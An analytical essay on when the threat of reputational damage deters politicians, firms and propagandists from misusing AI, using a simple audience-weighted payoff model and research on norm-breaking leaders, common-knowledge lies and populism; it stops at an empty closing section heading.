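# Reputational Deterrence of AI Misuse, and Actors Who Gain from Open Norm-Breaking

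## How the threat of a damaged reputation deters, and when it does the opposite

Reputational deterrence means that people or organisations hold back from misconduct because they expect a bad reputation to lose them votes, customers, work or the cooperation of others. Governments, journalists and campaign groups rely on it where the law is absent, slow or hard to enforce, and they now also use it against the misuse of artificial intelligence. They publicise faked images, press the politicians or companies behind them to apologise, and ask whole industries to promise better conduct. These methods depend on exposure harming those responsible, which it probably does for most people and firms. But some politicians, parties, companies and propagandists lose nothing when the public sees them misbehave, and a few gain attention, supporters or customers from it.

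### Norms, sanctions and three instruments

A norm is a shared expectation about how people ought to behave, whether or not a law backs it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that people prefer to follow a norm provided they believe both that others follow it and that others think everyone ought to. A person can hold one of these beliefs without the other. A candidate whose rivals all post unlabelled AI images may know that voters would like labels and still see no reason to be the only one who adds them.

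In their review *The social dynamics of breaking the rules*, van Kleef, Wanders and colleagues (2015) define norms more narrowly, as rules that guide conduct without the force of law. The wider definition works better for AI misuse, because the same act can break a law in one place and merely offend people in another. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) counts twenty-six American states that passed laws between 2019 and 2025 to prohibit deceptive or harmful AI content in elections or to require its disclosure. Voters in the other twenty-four may expect the same conduct even though no state law requires it.

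A reputational sanction is a loss that people impose on an actor when they think worse of it and withdraw votes, business, work or cooperation. Its size depends on many separate decisions by people who may never have spoken to one another, rather than being set by a judge like a fine. It also costs governments almost nothing, which explains much of its appeal.

Naming and shaming and public apologies both work through reputational sanctions. Naming and shaming means publicly identifying an actor and its breach so that others will disapprove and act on it. The political scientist Rochelle Terman, interviewed in UChicago News' *When does shaming work*, describes how governments, the United Nations and groups such as Amnesty International publicly condemn a country's violations and urge reform. In a public apology, which comes after exposure, the actor admits the breach and accepts that the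 norm applied, usually in the hope of a smaller loss.

A voluntary pledge is a public promise, made in advance, that no court or regulator can enforce. Leading AI companies began making such pledges to the White House in 2023, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) graded sixteen companies on eight commitments. The best company scored 83.3% and the worst 13.3%. Scores were particularly low on protecting model weights (the files that hold a trained model) and on third-party reporting. Outsiders can hardly check how well a company secures its files, so a firm that neglects this runs little risk of a scandal.

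Shaming, pledges and apologies work at different times, but all three depend on the actor having a reputation to lose. Shaming makes people more likely to learn of a breach, a pledge makes the breach a broken promise as well, and an apology is an attempt to save some of the reputation the actor would otherwise lose. An actor whose reputation would not suffer has no reputational reason to apologise or to keep a pledge.

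The threat of a damaged reputation can deter only visible misuse by identifiable actors, such as a party that posts a faked picture of an opponent or a company whose service turns photographs of real people into sexualised images. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024) separates tactics that exploit what an AI system can do, such as depicting a real person, from attacks on the AI systems themselves. Someone who breaks into an AI system under a false name puts no public reputation at risk.

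Using AI to portray a politician is not always misuse. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), by Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, journalists, influencers and political consultants, during and after the 2024 elections. It sorts AI portrayals of politicians by whether the AI is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal flatters or attacks, and it reserves the word "deepfake" for attacks that hide the AI. Those attacks are the clearest case of deceptive AI content, meaning images, sound or video that present as real something that did not happen. A cartoonish AI parody of a candidate may be cruel, but it deceives few people, and some viewers will not think it breaks any norm.

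### What has to happen before a reputation suffers

A reputational sanction harms an actor only if someone sees the breach, someone traces it to that actor, an audience disapproves, and that audience can withdraw something the actor wants.

Gueorguieva and colleagues collected websites, emails and X posts from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates for American office between 2023 and 2025. An automated detector flagged 6.1% of the images on X as AI-made. Two of the researchers checked 505 randomly chosen posts with flagged images and found no sign in any image or caption, from the candidate or the platform, that AI had been involved. Many of those images may be ordinary photographs that need no label, because in a test on 340 images, half of them AI-made, the detector wrongly flagged about one in ten genuine images. It also missed about a third of the AI images. Voters who rely on labels or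 detectors will therefore overlook many AI images.

Influencers and campaigns have reputations to lose if misuse is traced to them. Troll groups, which are networks of mostly anonymous accounts, and content farms, which build audiences to sell them or advertise to them, can abandon their names. Daepp and colleagues describe how an operator can easily change the handle, delete the old posts and start again. One person they interviewed had hired a commenting operation, then discovered that its accounts had previously posted for the party she opposed. So even a throwaway account can pick up a bad record, but its owner can usually erase it before the next sale.

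People condemn a breach only if they hold the norm. In *State shaming often ineffective*, an interview from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), Terman argues that shaming will fail where a country does not accept that the conduct is wrong, and that the country will more likely see the criticism as foreign meddling. Her example is Western criticism of Uganda and Nigeria over gay rights. Ritwick Shrivastav, an Indian political consultant, described a similar domestic case to Daepp and colleagues. His team made an AI image of a candidate deliberately cartoonish, and he believes the people who understood its message did "not care whether the image is real". He sells such images for a living and did not measure how people reacted, so this is only his hunch about his audience. If he is right, proving such an image false would only confirm what its viewers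 already know and do not mind.

Disapproval hurts when it comes from people who can withdraw something the actor needs. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a social media marketing firm in India, told the same researchers that he does not use his popular Instagram page to spread deceptive content for quick money because the industry is small and his clients know who he is. If they caught him, he said, "I won't get work afterward."

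Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used share prices to measure the reputational damage from penalties that British financial authorities imposed on listed firms between 2001 and January 2011. The authorities normally kept an investigation secret until it ended, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together. From 341 cases, the researchers kept the 40 in which the announcement was a clean surprise. They compared the change in each firm's share price over three days with the change predicted from the whole market's movement, subtracted the fine and any compensation, and treated the remaining loss as reputational. This loss averaged 1.41% of the firm's value, which they put at nearly nine times the size of the fines. The result suggests that investors disagreed with a 2009 newspaper comment, quoted in the paper, that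 dismissed such fines as carrying little shame.

For AI, the average loss matters less than how the losses varied with who was harmed. In the 26 cases where the misconduct harmed customers or investors, the reputational loss was 2.31%. In the other 14, where it harmed outsiders, for instance through lax controls on money laundering, Armour and colleagues found a gain of 0.43% that they could not distinguish from zero. With only 14 cases, they could have missed a modest loss, though they note that most earlier studies, mainly of American firms, found the same pattern. They explain that people who trade with a firm change their terms when it cheats people like them, but have no such reason to do so when it cheats somebody else.

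Victims of AI misuse often have no votes or business to withdraw from those responsible. A politician whose face a rival party fakes was never going to vote for that party, and a woman whose photograph a stranger "undresses" with an app may not be one of the app's customers. The people with the strongest grievance therefore have little power to deter misuse unless customers, advertisers or regulators take up their cause.

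### The classical condition for deterrence

The standard account of how penalties deter comes from the economist Gary Becker, whose essay on crime first appeared in 1968. As Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, puts it, a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Suppose the offence brings an income *Y*, the chance of conviction is *p*, and the punishment is worth *f* in money. The expected utility is then

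*p* × U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × U(*Y*),

where U is the utility of a given income. For someone indifferent to risk, this reduces to *Y* − *p* × *f*. Write *B* for the amount by which *Y* beats the best alternative, and the offence pays when *B* is larger than *p* × *f*. Deterrence therefore requires that the chance of being caught times the penalty exceed the gain. If an offence gains 100 and the police catch one offender in ten, the fine has to be above 1,000.

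Becker concluded that offenders need not have different motives from other people, only different benefits and costs. The same reasoning applies well outside criminology. A politician who shrugs off a scandal that would end a bank manager's career may be no more shameless than the bank manager, since the two answer to different people.

Criminologists have long suspected that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. A literature review by the research firm NSI (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the most important influence on behaviour, followed by its speed and then its severity. According to the review, deterrence often works, but its effects are usually weak. In one study of drug laws, differences in how people judged the risk explained about five percent of the variance. The ranking seems to favour naming and shaming, because publicity directly affects the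 likelihood of being found out.

A higher chance of detection deters misuse only if being found out is bad for the offender. In Becker's model it always is, because the punishment *f* is by definition a loss. Raising *p*, the probability of punishment, can therefore only make the offence less attractive, and a legislature that finds the deterrent too weak can raise *f*. No one legislates a reputational sanction. Its size, and whether it harms or benefits the offender, depend on how audiences react.

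### Adding up the audiences

To allow for this, replace the single penalty with the reactions of everyone who matters to the actor:

payoff = *B* + *p* × *R*.

*B* is still the gain from the breach, and *p* is now the chance of exposure. *R* is the net audience reaction, the weighted sum of each audience's reaction to the exposed breach. The audience weight is how much the actor depends on that audience. The actor is deterred when the payoff falls below zero. If there is one audience and it can only punish, *R* equals −*f* and the condition is the same as Becker's.

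The formula needs weights because the same criticism has different effects depending on who makes it. Terman found that among governments, condemnation from a strategic partner is risky for the critic and credible to the target, while condemnation from a rival is easy to make and easy to dismiss. She concludes in UChicago News that the critic matters at least as much as the criticism. She adds that because criticising a friend is risky and criticising an enemy is popular, states do most of their shaming where it is least likely to help. Party politics has the same bias, because the people keenest to expose a politician are his opponents, whose votes he never had.

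The numbers below are illustrative and don't estimate any real politician's or company's position. Both actors gain 1 from the breach and face the same three reactions, with only the weights differing: supporters like it (+4), undecided people dislike it (−2), and opponents hate it (−10). For the company, the supporters are its enthusiasts, the undecided are ordinary customers, and the opponents include advertisers and regulators it cannot do without.

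| | Reaction | Politician's weight | Company's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | +4 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Undecided people | −2 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Opponents | −10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| **Net audience reaction, *R*** | | **+1.2** | **−3.8** |
| Payoff if *p* = 0.2 | | 1.24 | 0.24 |
| Payoff if *p* = 0.9 | | 2.08 | −2.42 |

For the politician, *R* is 2.4 − 0.7 − 0.5 = +1.2. For the company, it is 0.4 − 1.2 − 3.0 = −3.8. If journalists and fact-checkers raise the chance of exposure from 0.2 to 0.9, the company's payoff drops from 0.24 to −2.42, and it stops. It would have stopped once the chance passed about 0.26. The politician's payoff rises from 1.24 to 2.08, so the same increase in exposure gives the politician more reason to continue.

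An onlooker would have trouble predicting this from the size of the outcry, which is a poor guide to *R*. Without weights, the reactions add up to −8 in both cases, and the loudest voices are hostile in both.

If the other two groups keep the same proportion to each other as in the table, the politician's *R* reaches zero when supporters carry a weight of about 0.43. Deterrence fails well before that point. Even at a 0.9 chance of exposure, the supporters' weight must be below about 0.27 to deter the breach. Between those two weights, the audiences on balance condemn the politician, who still has no reason to change.

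A large enough fine can still deter the exposed politician. If an authority imposes a fine in 30% of cases, a politician with a payoff of 2.08 stops only when the fine exceeds about 6.9, nearly seven times the original gain. At the lower level of exposure, a fine of about 4.1 would have been enough. So publicity that doesn't make a fine more likely makes the enforcer's job harder. But publicity often supplies evidence. If exposure also raised the chance of a fine from 30% to 50%, the fine needed would fall to about 4.2.

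The formula treats the gain and the reaction as separate, but for someone who depends on attention they may be the same thing, which the formula would then count twice. It also holds each audience's reaction fixed, although undecided people may grow angrier the longer a story runs. And since the actor decides before anyone has reacted, *R* is a forecast, which the actor can get wrong. A politician who overrates his supporters' loyalty may misbehave expecting to keep their support, and then lose it.

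### Deterrable, unpunished and rewarded actors

The sign of *R* sorts actors into three groups that call for different responses.

When *R* is below zero, exposure discourages the actor from misuse, but *p* × *R* still has to outweigh the gain to deter it. The usual tools should reduce misbehaviour by such actors: better detection, more journalism, labels that name the source and pledges that people can check.

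When *R* is near zero, reputation does not deter the actor. If *R* is exactly zero, the payoff is *B* whatever the chance of exposure, so any breach that brings a gain is worth committing. A mildly negative *R* may not deter either. With a gain of 1, any *R* above −1 leaves the actor undeterred even when exposure is certain. *R* can be near zero because no audience cares, because the people who care have no power over the actor, or because strong approval and strong anger cancel out. The actor behaves the same way in each case, but the remedies differ. Better information about the harm might overcome indifference. If the people who are angry have no power over the actor, more information does nothing until someone who does have power over it joins them.

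When *R* is above zero, exposure rewards the actor and becomes part of the reason for the breach. Supporters may see the breach as courage or as loyalty to them. Psychologists have found signs of this in more ordinary settings than politics. In a review, van Kleef and colleagues report that people respond to rule-breakers with anger and blame, yet also see them as more powerful, and give them power when the breach benefits others. The reviewers conclude that punishment from onlookers can discourage the next breach while a gain in status can encourage it. They leave open when each happens, which is the question *R* represents for a particular actor.

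Criminologists reached a similar three-way division earlier. Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, argued that a criminal sanction may reduce later offending, increase it or have no effect. He expected an increase when offenders think the sanction unfair and aimed at them personally, feel little bond with whoever imposes it, and refuse to acknowledge their shame. A weak bond with the punisher resembles a low audience weight. In Sherman's theory, however, punishment backfires through the offender's pride, whereas a politician rewarded by approving supporters needs neither pride nor grievance and could be acting on calculation alone.

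A leader who expects the public to resent foreign criticism might promote a law in order to provoke that criticism, Terman says in an interview with CISAC. She thinks this is likely what happened with Russia's law against "gay propaganda", which Western governments condemned and which probably helped Vladimir Putin at home. The Russian government defended the law as a protection for children. Both motives may have been present. The public response can't show which came first, and the domestic reward would have been the same either way.

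Populism is politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. The PopuList, a classification of European parties, adds to this definition the claim that politics should express the general will of the people. It lists far-left and far-right parties separately, since a party can be populist, far-left or far-right without being the others. De Vreese, Esser and colleagues (2018), in *Populism as an Expression of Political Communication Content and Style*, treat populism as a way of communicating that politicians use to varying degrees. They find it across the political spectrum, with capitalists a frequent target on the left and immigrants on the right. According to figures they cite, the average vote share of right-wing populist parties rose from under 7% in the 1960s to almost 14% in the 2010s, and that of left-wing populist parties from under 3% to almost 13%.

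Populism matters to the formula because the institutions that expose misuse, such as fact-checkers, newspapers, courts and international bodies, are easy to cast as the elite. Voters who accept that picture may ignore these institutions' disapproval or count it in the politician's favour. But being populist is not the same as being rewarded for exposure. A populist party that needs centrist voters or coalition partners can have a strongly negative *R*, and a politician with no populist message can sit in a district so safe that no scandal hurts him.

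Nobody can observe *R* directly, but one sign of it is whether the actor hides the breach. In the formula, each increase in the chance of exposure changes the payoff in proportion to *R*. An actor with a negative *R* therefore has a reason to conceal the breach, and will spend money and effort on it. An actor with an *R* of zero has no reason to conceal or advertise it, and will probably just be careless. An actor who goes out of their way to break a norm in public, with their name attached, is behaving like someone who expects to gain from being seen. The reward also seems to depend on intention. In the experiments that van Kleef and colleagues review, people gave less status to someone in the wrong clothes when the mistake looked accidental.

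Openness is only a clue that an actor gains from breaking norms. Some acts, such as campaign advertising, have to be public to work, and some actors misjudge their audience. Being open about AI can also be a way of following norms. The Indian creators whom Daepp and colleagues interviewed often made their use of AI obvious to avoid deceiving anyone, because they feared defamation charges and damage to their reputations. One of them, Divyendra Singh Jadoun, had stopped making synthetic media after a faked video of an actress brought the trade into disrepute. He later joined other technologists in a public pledge of transparency and put a visible watermark on his work, which is evidence that the threat to his reputation influenced him.

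An actor's response to exposure is more informative than how openly they acted in the first place. Someone with a negative *R* tends to delete the image, deny it, blame a junior employee or apologise, and does not do it again soon. A rewarded actor has an incentive to leave the image up, do it again and quote the critics to supporters. An unpunished actor may do nothing, which can look much like defiance from the outside.

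## Why some audiences reward leaders who break norms openly

A politician can gain from exposure only if some audience he depends on likes what it sees. Voters who feel that the political system ignores them may take open norm-breaking as proof that a leader is on their side. Onlookers may see it as a sign of strength, and loyal followers often excuse behavior in their own leader that they would punish in anyone else. Experiments have found all of these reactions, but only under particular conditions, and most research on scandals and insults finds that politicians lose support as a result.

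### Lies that nobody has to believe

Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2018), in *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue*, tried to explain why many Americans who voted for Donald Trump in 2016 thought him authentic even though they knew some of his statements were false. They distinguish two kinds of lie. A special-access lie is about facts that the speaker has access to and the listeners don't. Their example is Bill Clinton's 1998 denial that he had sexual relations with Monica Lewinsky, a White House intern. Clinton later admitted an inappropriate relationship but maintained that his testimony had been legally accurate. Someone who tells such a lie hopes nobody will find out, and so still treats truthfulness as something voters have a right to expect.

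A common-knowledge lie is a false statement that both speaker and listeners know is false. Hahl and colleagues cite Trump's claim that his electoral college victory was the biggest since Ronald Reagan's, which anyone could easily check. The example is imperfect because when a reporter corrected him, Trump answered that he had been given that information, and if he believed it, he was careless rather than lying. Hahl and colleagues accept that many lies only partly fit the definition. When a lie fits it fully, the speaker openly breaks the norm of truthfulness, and listeners who applaud take part in breaking it.

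Some audiences might applaud a leader who openly breaks norms because people often obey norms in public while disliking them in private, and he expresses what they hold back. Respectable politicians and institutions then have to condemn him, which makes his claim to be an outsider believable, because someone who hoped for their acceptance would not have provoked them. Aggrieved voters can't tell whether a polite opposition candidate really opposes the system they resent, even if he is more likeable and competent.

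This reasoning follows the theory of costly signalling, in which a signal is more reliable the more the sender gives up to send it. Here the leader gives up standing with the establishment, so the lie would prove nothing if nobody condemned it. This means one audience's reaction can affect another's. Opponents' anger does a politician little direct harm because their audience weight is small, but it can also raise approval among supporters, whose weight is large. Some actors may therefore provoke that anger on purpose.

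Hahl and colleagues think Trump was especially convincing because the cultural elite had shunned him for years before he ran. But a candidate the elite has already rejected has little elite approval left to lose, so each new breach should prove less than the last. They answer, in effect, that the breaches reminded voters of what he had already given up. That may be right, though it suggests that a newcomer's first scandal signals more than a veteran's later ones.

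The theory applies only to voters who already think the system treats them unfairly. Hahl and colleagues borrow the term "crisis of legitimacy" from the political sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset and describe two forms of it. In a representation crisis, outsiders think that the people in charge govern for themselves or for a favoured group. Huey Long, the Louisiana politician who attacked Franklin Roosevelt's early administration under the slogan "share our wealth", appealed to such voters. In a power-devaluation crisis, a group that used to be on top thinks that the authorities now favour newcomers at its expense. The Ku Klux Klan of the 1920s recruited people with this grievance, claiming that the government served corporations by inviting in masses of unskilled immigrants.

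### The simulated college election

To test the theory away from real politics, the researchers invented a college election. They recruited 424 people online in January 2017 for a study of the representation crisis and 400 others that April for a study of the power-devaluation crisis. Participants ranked paintings by Klee and Kandinsky and were told that their answers revealed a personality type, Q2 or S2, though the researchers had assigned the types at random. One candidate was a Q2 and the other an S2, so every participant shared a type with one of them, whatever their political party. The candidates disagreed about banning alcohol on campus.

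Each study used four versions of the story, which differed in two further ways. People of both types read each version, making eight groups of about fifty. First, half the versions made the system look unfair to one side. In the first study, for example, the incumbents' candidate ignored a student's request for help with financial aid in the unfair versions and took the case to the dean in the fair ones. Second, half the versions had the candidate who opposed the ban tell an open lie. He always said that the research linking alcohol to sexual assault had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and in half the versions this was true. In the rest, readers already knew that a peer-reviewed journal had published it, and he added that the two professors behind it had "a radical feminist agenda".

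Participants rated how authentic he seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the average ratings from people on his own side:

| | Honest candidate | Lying candidate | Effect of lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: his side feels unrepresented | 3.68 | 5.61 | +1.93 |
| Study 1: the system looks fair | 4.46 | 3.46 | −1.00 |
| Study 2: his side feels displaced | 4.71 | 5.22 | +0.51 |
| Study 2: the system looks fair | 4.72 | 3.68 | −1.04 |

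Lying made a candidate seem more authentic to participants on his own side only when the system looked unfair to them. When the system looked fair, lying lowered his authenticity rating by about a point in both studies, even among his own side. Participants on the other side never found the lying candidate more authentic than the honest one.

The gain was nearly four times as large in the first study as in the second. Part of the difference came from the honest candidate, whose own side rated him 0.78 lower when it felt unrepresented, while his rating did not fall among people who felt displaced. People who feel shut out may come to distrust even a well-behaved critic of the system.

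Men and women showed the same pattern, as did Trump and Hillary Clinton voters, though each comparison rests on groups of fewer than thirty people. Ezra Zuckerman Sivan, one of the researchers, said in the MIT Sloan School of Management article *When the 'lying demagogue' is the authentic candidate* that anyone who feels sufficiently aggrieved can respond this way.

The lying candidate always insulted the professors as well, so the studies can't separate the effect of the lie from that of the insult. Participants didn't vote, but they expected the liar to win more enthusiastic support from opponents of the ban when the system looked unfair. In the first study, the liar's own side rated him slightly less considerate than the honest candidate (3.07 against 3.36), and Hahl and colleagues describe him as an "authentic jerk".

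A survey of 402 people eight days after the 2016 election suggests that some real voters reasoned similarly. Respondents considered a 2012 tweet in which Trump wrote that the Chinese had created the concept of global warming to hurt American manufacturing. Trump said in 2016 that he had been joking. Most Trump voters accepted that the statement was false, and they were more likely than Clinton voters to see it as a protest against the elite. About 62% of Trump voters rated him highly authentic. But the researchers had told everyone beforehand that the statement was false, which must have made some people more willing to agree that it was, and the sample was not representative of American voters.

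### Obvious AI images and realistic fakes

None of this research used AI, but one can infer from it that an obviously synthetic "meme" should work much like a common-knowledge lie, while a realistic fake should not.

Suppose a political party posts an obviously fake AI picture of a rival kneeling before a sack of money. The picture isn't strictly a lie, because it doesn't present the scene as fact, and the norm it breaks may have more to do with dignity or fair play than with truth. A fact-checker who proves that the picture is AI-generated tells the party's supporters nothing new, and an indignant editorial may persuade them that the party has upset the right people.

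A realistic fake of the same rival taking a bribe works only if people believe it, so, like a special-access lie, it fails once someone exposes it. The people it fooled probably include many of the party's own supporters, who then learn that their own side deceived them. That wrongs them, and they can hardly see it as something done on their behalf. Experiments on deceptive AI in campaigns test this more directly.

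The same picture can belong to both categories. People who follow the party's account may take it as a joke, while someone who gets a cropped copy from a cousin, without a caption, takes it for a photograph. A campaign caught with a realistic fake can also say that nobody was supposed to believe it, in effect claiming afterwards that the lie was common knowledge. Supporters who had seen through the fake could accept that easily, but it would be harder for those who had believed it and passed it on.

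### Looking powerful and winning followers

Breaking a norm also makes a person look powerful. In *Breaking the rules to rise to power*, van Kleef, Homan and colleagues (2011) ran four studies of people who took coffee from someone else's can, broke bookkeeping rules, dropped cigarette ash on the floor or put their feet on a table. Onlookers thought each of them more powerful than people who behaved properly. The researchers argued that someone who ignores a rule appears free to do as they please. Because powerful people do have more freedom to break norms, the researchers warned of "a self-perpetuating cycle of power and immorality" (quoted by the British Psychological Society).

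*How norm violators rise and fall in the eyes of others* (Wanders, Homan and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies, with 203 and 132 participants, in which observers saw norm-breakers as freer to act as they wished, but as less powerful if they were sanctioned. If the same holds in politics, a leader could look stronger after criticism that has no consequences and weaker after a penalty that visibly harms him.

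People don't necessarily follow someone who looks powerful. In *Rebels with a cause?*, van Kleef, Wanders and colleagues (2023) distinguish dominance, which is rank taken by force or intimidation, from prestige, which others grant freely out of respect. They asked 145 students to imagine a fit-looking driver who parks either in an ordinary space or in one for disabled people. The students rated the driver in the disabled space as more dominant (4.84 against 3.86 on a seven-point scale) and less prestigious (3.49 against 4.12). People are generally reluctant to choose leaders for dominance alone, so this kind of norm-breaking seems unlikely to win followers.

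Van Kleef and colleagues explain the dominance as another costly signal, because only someone who could withstand punishment would risk it. In the college election, the signal showed commitment to a group, but here it shows toughness. A voter could reasonably want commitment in a leader and be wary of toughness.

An audience's response depends heavily on whose norm a person breaks. In another of the 2023 studies, 374 Americans read about a student choosing a coloured stole for a graduation ceremony. The university prescribed one colour, and the student's fraternity or sorority prescribed either the same colour or a different one. Participants estimated how strongly fellow members would back the student for the group's alumni board. A student who obeyed both the university and the group scored 5.06 out of 7. One who defied the university to obey the group scored highest, at 5.61. One who defied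 the group to obey the university scored 3.40, and one who defied both scored 2.98. Van Kleef and colleagues suspect that the student who defied only the university did best because he or she had taken a risk to honour the group.

However, the risk has to serve a purpose. In a further experiment, participants gave more leadership tasks to a colleague who had to break the organisation's norm to follow the team's than to one who broke it but could have followed both.

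A graduation stole harms nobody, and the participants were guessing how other people would react, so the scores can't be applied to faked images. But politics often has the same structure. If a party's supporters despise the mainstream press, the party can break journalists' norms about images while following its supporters' norms in the same post.

Some leaders get around rules rather than obey or break them. Homan, Wanders and colleagues (2024), in *Better to Bend Than to Break?*, call this rule-bending. Their example is Tesla, which lacked permission to sell its electric cars and instead sold memberships that cost as much as a car and came with a free one. In two experiments, with 149 and 480 participants, people saw rule-breakers as dominant but lacking prestige, and granted them less leadership than those who obeyed. They saw rule-benders as both dominant and prestigious, and found them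 more attractive as leaders than rule-breakers. Competition between groups improved the standing of both breakers and benders. An election is a competition, so a campaign that fakes an opponent's voice may well do better with its supporters if it adds the tiny label the law requires than if it leaves the label off.

*How norm violations shape social hierarchies*, an analysis of fourteen studies with 1,704 participants, found that people of higher standing granted norm-breakers less power than people of lower standing did. The difference was associated with lasting traits, such as socioeconomic status or a general sense of power, and didn't appear when researchers temporarily put people in a high or low position. Journalists, officials and academics do much of the public condemning, and most have fairly high standing, so they may overestimate how appalled other people are.

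According to *Climbing the ladder or falling from grace?* (2020), norm-breakers rise when observers see their acts as an opportunity, meaning that the acts promote the group's goals. They fall when observers see a threat to their own interests or their culture's goals. *Prosocial norm violations fuel power affordance* (2012) had already shown that breaking even a minor rule for other people's sake, such as a ban on closing a window, can help a norm-breaker rise.

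Gerben van Kleef and four co-authors have since added fear to this account. As AICE, a research centre at the University of Amsterdam, summarises their model, people who find a breach disruptive become angry and oppose it, those who see a benefit in it feel admiration and support it, and those who feel personally threatened become afraid and put up with it. The silence of this last group could easily look like indifference in an opinion poll, and it still lets the norm weaken.

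### Credit with one's own side

Followers can also forgive a breach they don't admire. *Teflon leadership* (Metz and Kövesdi, 2026) brings together three theories of why they do. The article develops concepts from earlier findings and reports no new data.

Idiosyncrasy credit, which the psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed in 1958, is trust that leaders build up by being competent and keeping the group's norms. Leaders can draw on this trust when they break a norm, but a long crisis or poor results can exhaust it. Leaders don't have to build up transgression credit. Followers give it to a leader who embodies the group because they want to stay loyal to both the leader and the group's values, and they escape the conflict by playing down the breach. Followers give innovation credit in advance to new or future leaders, whom they expect to do things differently. They judge current and former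 leaders more harshly for breaking the same norms.

Metz and Kövesdi illustrate transgression credit with a study of British tweets about two men accused of breaking pandemic lockdown rules. Conservative MPs and supporters were more lenient towards Boris Johnson, the prime minister, than towards Dominic Cummings, his adviser. Johnson said he had not realised he was breaking the rules, and Cummings said he had acted reasonably. Both men belonged to the same political camp, and the researchers attribute the difference to Johnson's role as the symbol of his party.

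Credit has limits. Followers punish a leader who breaks norms for personal gain as severely as they would punish an ordinary member. Openly racist behaviour can cost a leader the privilege altogether. In one study that Metz and Kövesdi cite, supporters who faced undeniable evidence of their leader's wrongdoing felt more betrayed than independent voters did. Trump's supporters judged deception and abuse of power less harshly than other people did, but many people in both parties condemned what they saw as his incitement of the Capitol riot in January 2021. (Trump denies inciting it, and the Senate acquitted him.)

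Most of this explains why a leader escapes punishment rather than why audiences reward one. In the illustrative figures for a politician who gains from exposure, supporters react to the breach with +4 and have a weight of 0.60, which brings the net audience reaction to +1.2. If those supporters only forgave him, their reaction would be zero and the net reaction would be −1.2. His payoff would then be −0.08 at a 0.9 chance of exposure, just enough to deter him, but 0.76 at a 0.2 chance. Innovation credit comes closer to a reward, since followers can take a newcomer's breach as a sign of vision.

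### How often norm-breaking costs support

A leader's immunity to political damage is easy to overestimate. Metz and Kövesdi cite research showing that Ronald Reagan's popularity fell during crises and later recovered, although the Democratic congresswoman Pat Schroeder called him a "Teflon president" in 1983.

They also report a 2018 meta-analysis by Christian von Sikorski of 78 studies with more than 54,000 participants, which found that scandals significantly harm how people judge politicians. The damage varies with the kind of scandal, the candidate and what people thought beforehand. But scandals usually begin with something the politician hoped to hide, such as a bribe or an affair, so the meta-analysis is better evidence about concealed misconduct, the counterpart of the special-access lie, than about open norm-breaking.

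The political scientist Brandon Rottinghaus examined more than 800 scandals involving American presidents, governors and members of Congress between 1972 and 2021. Metz and Kövesdi summarise his argument as saying that survival in office has come to depend less on how serious the offence was than on how loyal the politician's base is. That supports the idea of credit, but a politician can survive a scandal without gaining from it. In earlier work, Rottinghaus found that candidates caught in scandals raised less money and lost endorsements.

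Populist language is a milder provocation than open norm-breaking, but it still tends to make politicians slightly less popular. In a survey experiment that YouGov ran in Britain in March 2022, 8,890 people rated an invented candidate before and after reading that candidate's argument on one of nine issues. Some read a plain argument, and others read one for the same position that praised the British people and attacked out-of-touch elites. The populist version lowered the candidate's rating by 0.06 of a standard deviation compared with the plain one, a small but statistically significant difference. The drop came from people with weak populist attitudes. People with strong populist attitudes didn't punish the candidate, but there was no clear sign that they rewarded the candidate either. The populist version also made people who already liked the candidate more likely to adopt the candidate's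 view on the issue, and others less likely to. Because the candidate was invented, they had no record or party, and so little existing goodwill to offset the penalty.

Insults seem to do no better. Frimer and Skitka (2018) found in *The Montagu Principle* that incivility lowered politicians' approval even with their political base, although politicians often assume that personal attacks on opponents are "red meat" for their most partisan supporters. Attackers also "gain no advantage in how people perceive their opponents", the two psychologists write, as quoted in Pacific Standard's *Are Trump's Tweets Self-Defeating?* The psychologist Matthew Feinberg, who has found that incivility makes people less interested in what politicians have to say, says he isn't sure why so many politicians have turned to it.

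Attention may partly explain why some audiences reward leaders who break norms openly. *If we don't like polarizing politicians, why do we get them?* (Grossmann, 2025), a podcast with the political scientist Mia Costa, reports her finding that divisive attacks bring viral posts, cable news appearances and donations, although most Americans neither like nor reward them. Politicians who avoid such attacks do better in elections and in passing laws. A politician who depends more on small donors and airtime than on the average voter could still benefit from divisive attacks.

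Some voters also see little to object to. *Incivility Does Not Exist* links populist beliefs and feelings of social marginalisation to a lower tendency to perceive candidates' behaviour as uncivil, and finds that punishment depends partly on that perception. These sound like the aggrieved voters in Hahl and colleagues' theory, except that those voters recognise the breach and like it, whereas these hardly notice one. Fact-checks and condemnation might inform voters who hadn't noticed the breach, but condemnation could backfire with those who recognised and enjoyed it.

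### When the reaction is positive

These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the college election, too, the candidate lost a point with his own side for lying when the system looked fair, and most studies of scandal and incivility average the responses of people who feel no particular grievance.

Supporters seem to reward open norm-breaking when they believe the system is unfair to them and the leader breaks other people's norms. They also have to think the breach serves them, since they turn against leaders who break norms for personal gain. Experiments have tested each of these conditions, though mostly with harmless offences or invented candidates. Two more conditions seem likely for AI images, but they are inferences. Supporters would have to know the image is fake, and the condemnation would have to be loud enough for them to hear without visibly damaging the leader.

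An enthusiastic base helps a norm-breaking leader only if its approval outweighs everyone else's disapproval. For the illustrative politician, the net audience reaction falls to zero if supporters' approval drops from +4 to +2 and the weights stay the same. Winning office could cause such a drop, because supporters whose leader now runs the government have less reason to think the system is against them. But Hahl and colleagues also suggest that people may keep backing a leader's obvious lies to show loyalty to one another, and this loyalty could outlast the grievance.

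## What deceptive AI costs the campaigns that use it

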